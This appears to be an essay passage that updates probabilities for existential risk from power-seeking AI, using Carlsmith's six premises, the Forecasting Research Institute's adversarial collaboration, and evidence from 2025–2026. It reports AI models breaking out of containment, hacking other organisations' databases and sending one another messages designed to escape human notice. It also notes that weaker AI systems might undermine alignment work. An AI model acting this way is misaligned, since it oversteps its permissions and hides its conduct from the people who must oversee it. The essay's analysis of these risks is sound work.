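In April and May 2023, the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration tried to find out what would bring their views closer together. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason their estimates had moved.

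They also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by about 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration like this would change their estimates. Several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

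The 1/x limit helps explain why the gap is so hard to close. If a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a 5% chance of a worrying test result, seeing one can't take her above 2%. That is still only a tenth of the estimate of someone at 20%. To go higher, she would need several surprises or a reason to decide that her original 0.1% was a mistake.

Near-term economic effects and most kinds of progress in AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, which corresponds to Carlsmith's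 third premise, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking, which correspond to his fourth and fifth. Evidence that changes one group's estimate may therefore have little effect on the other's.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers have noticed something new, but if they are all watching one another, the whole group's estimates could shift with little evidence.

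### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI capabilities bear most directly on the first premise, and AI has progressed faster than most people expected. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest such tasks took 1.5 hours when it began a survey on 20 April 2026. By 8 May, METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which completed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

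Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Robins adds that AI produced revolutionary breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science over the past year. A reader who started with Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise could reasonably raise it to 95%. If they kept his other credences, the overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.5%.

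Someone who expected this progress has less reason to revise their estimate. Carlsmith says he had predicted rapid improvement in language models but was still alarmed when he used one, which he takes as a sign that he hadn't fully believed his prediction. Other people had more reason to be surprised. Around 2020, a few argued that progress would have to stall, because an OpenAI analysis had found that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. The doubling time was probably closer to six to ten months, so developers could keep scaling for much longer.

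The spread of AI agents supports the second premise. Carlsmith's main doubt about it was that simple tools without planning or strategic awareness might do nearly all the valuable work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that since December 2025, more than 70 agent platforms have adopted a standard for giving agents specialised knowledge. Developers would hardly have built so many without demand for software that plans and acts. This is weaker evidence about strategic awareness, because a coding agent can be very useful without a model of how to gain power over people. Raising the credence in this premise from 80% to 90%, and in the first to 95%, gives a total of 8.4%.

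Recent admissions by AI companies make the third premise more likely. According to Robins, OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged they can't prevent their models from breaking out of the closed environments meant to contain them. A system whose objectives matched its developers' wishes would have little reason to break out. But a reader who already expected alignment to be hard has less reason to raise their credence in the premise. Robins, who is very pessimistic about current methods, says nothing he saw in the past year substantially changed his credence that people can align superhuman AI.

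Developers also express more doubt about their own methods than they used to. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki knows more about these systems than most reviewers of Carlsmith's report did. He also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, which would make dangerous systems less likely to reach the public.

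The relevant events for the fourth premise are those in which AI systems caused harm because of their own objectives. Besides the breakouts, Robins mentions models that hacked into other organisations' databases and sent one another messages designed to escape human notice. These incidents show that companies will run systems that misbehave, though the damage was far below a trillion dollars. In the survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. That threshold is much lower than Carlsmith's, and the most common scenarios were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which don't require a power-seeking AI system. The incidents justify at most a small increase in the credence for the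 fourth premise.

The reaction to the same incidents is mildly encouraging for the fifth premise. People who work on AI safety had long feared that AI would go from harmless to lethal without warning. After seeing laboratories and officials respond to the incidents, Robins raised his credence that people would identify and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%. OpenAI stopped training its frontier models on the live internet in October 2026, citing significant risks. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help slow AI development.

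Some of this good news bears on the fourth premise rather than the fifth, which already supposes that precautions failed to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. The American government has shown that it can act quickly, but not yet that it would act against a system that escaped control. In June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which Robins attributes to fear that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks.

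International restraint would matter more, and Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it may be easier than people assume. In his example, two countries are deciding whether to rush to build AI far more capable than any human. A country that gets there first faces a 50% chance of extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so a country that understands this may want to hold back too. The argument lowers the credence in the fifth premise only to the extent that governments believe the risks are this large, and Carlsmith still considers agreements between countries the hardest part of the problem.

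Little new evidence bears on the sixth premise. Robins observes that AI systems have still done things they admit are wrong, even as they have become more intelligent. This counts slightly against the hope that a very intelligent system would use its power well, but he calls it weak evidence. Even certainty that the premise is true would multiply the total by only 1.05.

Suppose a reader who began with Carlsmith's credences now gives the six premises 95%, 90%, 50%, 70%, 35% and 95%. Her total is about 10%, almost twice his original figure of about 5%. Her changes to the first two premises multiply the total by 1.64, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by 1.08, while her change to the fifth reduces it by an eighth. These numbers are only one reading of the evidence. If she were much more impressed by the recent reaction to AI failures and cut her credence in the fifth premise to 18%, her total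 would be back at about 5%.

### Newer estimates

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy the entire future of the human species in the double digits. This is consistent with his earlier "above 10%", but it doesn't show whether he became more worried after 2022, because the new figure has no deadline, isn't limited to the six premises and could mean anything from 10% upwards.

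Carlsmith did say that he became more pessimistic after spending much of a year writing out the most promising plan he knew for aligning superhuman AI. As he describes it, the plan is either to get lucky and find that alignment doesn't need major scientific advances, or to have weaker AI systems make those advances very quickly. People would struggle to check those systems' work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine it. This bears on the third premise, and he again changed his mind by thinking through something he already partly knew.

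The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to track such changes automatically. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophes. It also gives human experts' median forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search for news and update their forecasts every week, and also estimate how each risk would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected. With enough weekly forecasts on enough questions, researchers could check whether the forecasts satisfy conservation of expected evidence. If forecasts that rose one week also rose on average the next, counting the occasional sharp falls, the models would be reacting too slowly to the news.
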